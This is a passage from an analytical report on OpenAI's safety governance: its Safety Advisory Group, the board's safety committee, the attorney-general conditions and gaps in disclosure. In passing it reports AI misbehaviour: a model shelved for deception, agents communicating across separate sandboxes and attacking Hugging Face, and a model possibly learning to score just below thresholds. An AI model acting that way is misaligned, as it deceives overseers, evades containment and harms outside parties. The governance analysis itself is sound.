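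Disbanding the team would not have violated the 2025 framework, which doesn't assign it any duties by name. In practice, though, specialists might miss a risk that spans their subjects. Constantin concluded that no single team now had a complete view. The SAG still has one on paper, so it is more important to know who is in the group and how much time it gets.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may be getting less time for its reviews. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that this had made it harder to coordinate safety work, according to Gizmodo. The Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for an SAG review. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, and Jain initially replaced him as interim head.

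### What the board's committee can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest check on Leadership. Its powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to the reorganization.

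Several conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) affect launches:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and must have, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require new protections or halt a release, even if the risk thresholds would permit the launch.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings.
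- On safety and security, the company's board may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.

The power to halt a release regardless of the thresholds is the most important of these. It lets the committee stop a model that OpenAI has rated below High, or one with a fault outside the tracked categories, such as the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework doesn't mention this power. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

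The rule about stockholders covers directors, but under the framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the launch decision as an executive. The memorandum does not make clear whether the rule also applies to that person.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could be just words on paper (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

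The Safety and Security Committee had four members in November 2025, all directors of OpenAI. They included the chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, which weakens the separation between the two boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore lists a further condition: within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board.

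In September 2026, Kolter was still the only one in that position, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by critics of the restructuring from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI had added two directors, but it put them on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is a member of the committee and only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the condition.

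The committee may also lack the staff to use its powers well. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although it has the right to stop a launch.

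### Has anyone been overruled?

No publicly known case exists of Leadership overruling the SAG or of the board reversing Leadership. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose such cases. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it had acted "in accord with" the SAG's recommendation to treat the model as High. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentioned a recommendation and a decision on the safeguards without saying whether they matched.

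More is known about the board's committee because of a lawsuit. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice "formally requested a delay" and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain.

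So the committee has used its power, and OpenAI has apparently complied. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the models or the problems. One of the models might be gpt-oss, which Altman postponed for more safety tests in July 2025, though no public evidence connects the committee to that delay.

The framework arguably required OpenAI to publish more about these delays. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to explain its reasoning and to disclose anything else about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If the committee delayed a model until OpenAI fixed a problem, the fix was presumably decisive. None of the passages the table is based on mentions such a delay.

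The committee's role in the Hugging Face breach is also unclear. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating across separate sandboxes as early as May but had not understood what it meant. The group could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

### Can a reader contest the reasoning?

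A good safety document states its claim, gives the evidence, explains how the evidence supports the claim and answers the main objections. Here is how five of OpenAI's most important claims compare with that standard.

| Claim | Evidence published | Step from evidence to claim | Objections answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 is below High in biology | Test scores and expert baselines | No thresholds given | No |
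| ChatGPT agent's safeguards are sufficient | Results for each layer, outside attacks | Three reasons, but no limit on acceptable risk | Some |
| gpt-oss is below High even after malicious fine-tuning | Dangerous versions compared with o3 and rival models | One threshold, plus the comparison with o3 | Several |
| GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy | Substitute tests | Expert judgment, without the reasoning | No |
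| GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Two attacks on real products, many benchmarks | Unclear which condition it meets | No; a less favorable outside result goes undiscussed |

OpenAI stated all five claims clearly enough to dispute, and the evidence became much more detailed over time. The weak point is usually the reasoning from the evidence to the claims. To check a rating, a reader needs the model's scores, the threshold for each test and the rule for combining the results.

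OpenAI has published different parts of its method for rating a model High in different categories. In late 2025 it said that a model must pass all three cybersecurity tests before OpenAI will consider it High in that category, but it gave no thresholds in the text. With GPT-6 Astra it published four biology thresholds, but no rule for how many a model must pass. Astra passed three and OpenAI treated it as High. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have done the same if Astra had passed two.

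OpenAI has good reason to allow for judgment, because tests become too easy or turn out to have faults, and a rigid rule could then force a rating that is too high or too low. But judgment makes the explanation more important. If the SAG decides that a passing score doesn't count, or that a failing one isn't reassuring, it must have a reason, and it could usually state that reason in a sentence or two.

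The gpt-oss paper comes closest to an exchange of arguments, because OpenAI printed outside reviewers' recommendations and explained why it had rejected three of the urgent ones. OpenAI could use this format for any model rated High or Critical, not only open-weight ones.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI answered critics of its claim about autonomy by citing substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG. Relying on expert judgment is reasonable when tests are poor, but outsiders can't assess that judgment without knowing who the experts are and why they reached their conclusion.

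### What secrecy protects

The framework lets OpenAI redact or summarize what it publishes "to protect intellectual property or safety". The safety reason is serious because a complete Safeguards Report would show attackers which requests the monitors miss, which jailbreaks nearly worked and how long human reviewers take to respond. A detailed biological threat model could also help someone plan an attack.

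Protecting intellectual property can justify keeping other details private, such as training methods and the internal code that OpenAI uses to test self-improvement.

Neither reason applies to most of what is missing about the decisions. An attacker would gain nothing from learning who chairs the SAG, what it recommended and when, or whether Leadership agreed, and a competitor would gain little. The same is true of the committee's two delays, at least once OpenAI has fixed the problems behind them.

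Whether OpenAI should publish its thresholds is harder to judge. A model that encountered them in its training data might learn to score just below them, which is some reason to keep them private. But OpenAI published biology thresholds in the GPT-6 Astra card a year after declining to share its full set with METR, which suggests that safety had not required withholding them. It still hasn't published the self-improvement threshold that GPT-6 Astra fell short of, though that threshold is a pass mark for fixing bugs and would be of little use to an attacker.

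A better argument for keeping the SAG's discussions private, which the framework doesn't make, is that members may speak more freely if their objections won't be made public. That would justify withholding minutes and individual votes. OpenAI could still publish the group's recommendation, or state that some members disagreed and summarize why.

### Launches with no card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The company had advertised it as better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions. Obsolete compared this with the release of deep research, which OpenAI launched weeks before publishing a system card that called it a frontier model. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the label whether a system card will be available at launch.

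GPT-4.1 may not have needed a full set of dangerous-capability tests, since OpenAI found that even o3, released two days later with a system card, was below High. But launching a model without a card leaves no public record of the decision to exempt it. The SAG now decides unclear cases, and OpenAI could publish a short notice of the SAG's conclusion and reason with very little effort.

The framework's definition of a covered launch could allow more exemptions in future. The definition includes any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". On a strict reading, once OpenAI has a report covering High risks in biology, another High model with the same protections might need no new review for that category. But the framework also lists every frontier model as an example of a covered launch, which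 suggests that such a model would still need one. OpenAI has continued to publish system cards for its leading models.

The documents leave a larger gap around models that stay inside the company. The framework can cover powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, but OpenAI's promise to publish results applies to "major deployments", and the company hasn't made clear whether internal use counts. The models that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased one. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, after the harm had occurred.

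### How outsiders grade the disclosures

Independent assessments have been mixed. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had published decent evidence for its biology safeguards but not a complete safety case, while Coggins and colleagues focused on how little the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to do.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies, credits OpenAI with strong external testing, a comparatively broad assessment of risks, and regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use. The index recommends, among other changes, that OpenAI remove Leadership's power to override the SAG.

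That change would make the group's recommendations binding and give it the veto that thezvi found missing in 2023. On its own, though, it might achieve less than it seems to, because Leadership would still choose the members. It would achieve more if the board appointed them, or if some came from outside the company.

Not For Private Gain looked at the commitments OpenAI had made to the two attorneys general and tried to check each one against public information. These were its findings for 20 commitments:

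| Finding | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The authors had opposed the restructuring, so their "potentially noncompliant" findings deserve some caution. In one finding, they cite the Hugging Face breach and other incidents over the past year as reasons to doubt that the company is putting safety first. Such incidents raise the question, but they don't show what the directors considered when making decisions. The largest group in the table is "presumed compliant", where the authors found no sign of a violation and often no direct confirmation of compliance either. That group includes the committee's approval right. OpenAI agreed to give California the contract that creates the right but has not published the terms, so the public can't tell which launch decisions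 need the committee's consent.

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. Not For Private Gain described it as a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the SAG's recommendations only inform OpenAI's justification for accepting a risk. OpenAI says the two documents work together, and the newer one refers readers to the older for details of who decides, but the newer one, which OpenAI designated as its framework under California law, describes a weaker role for the SAG.
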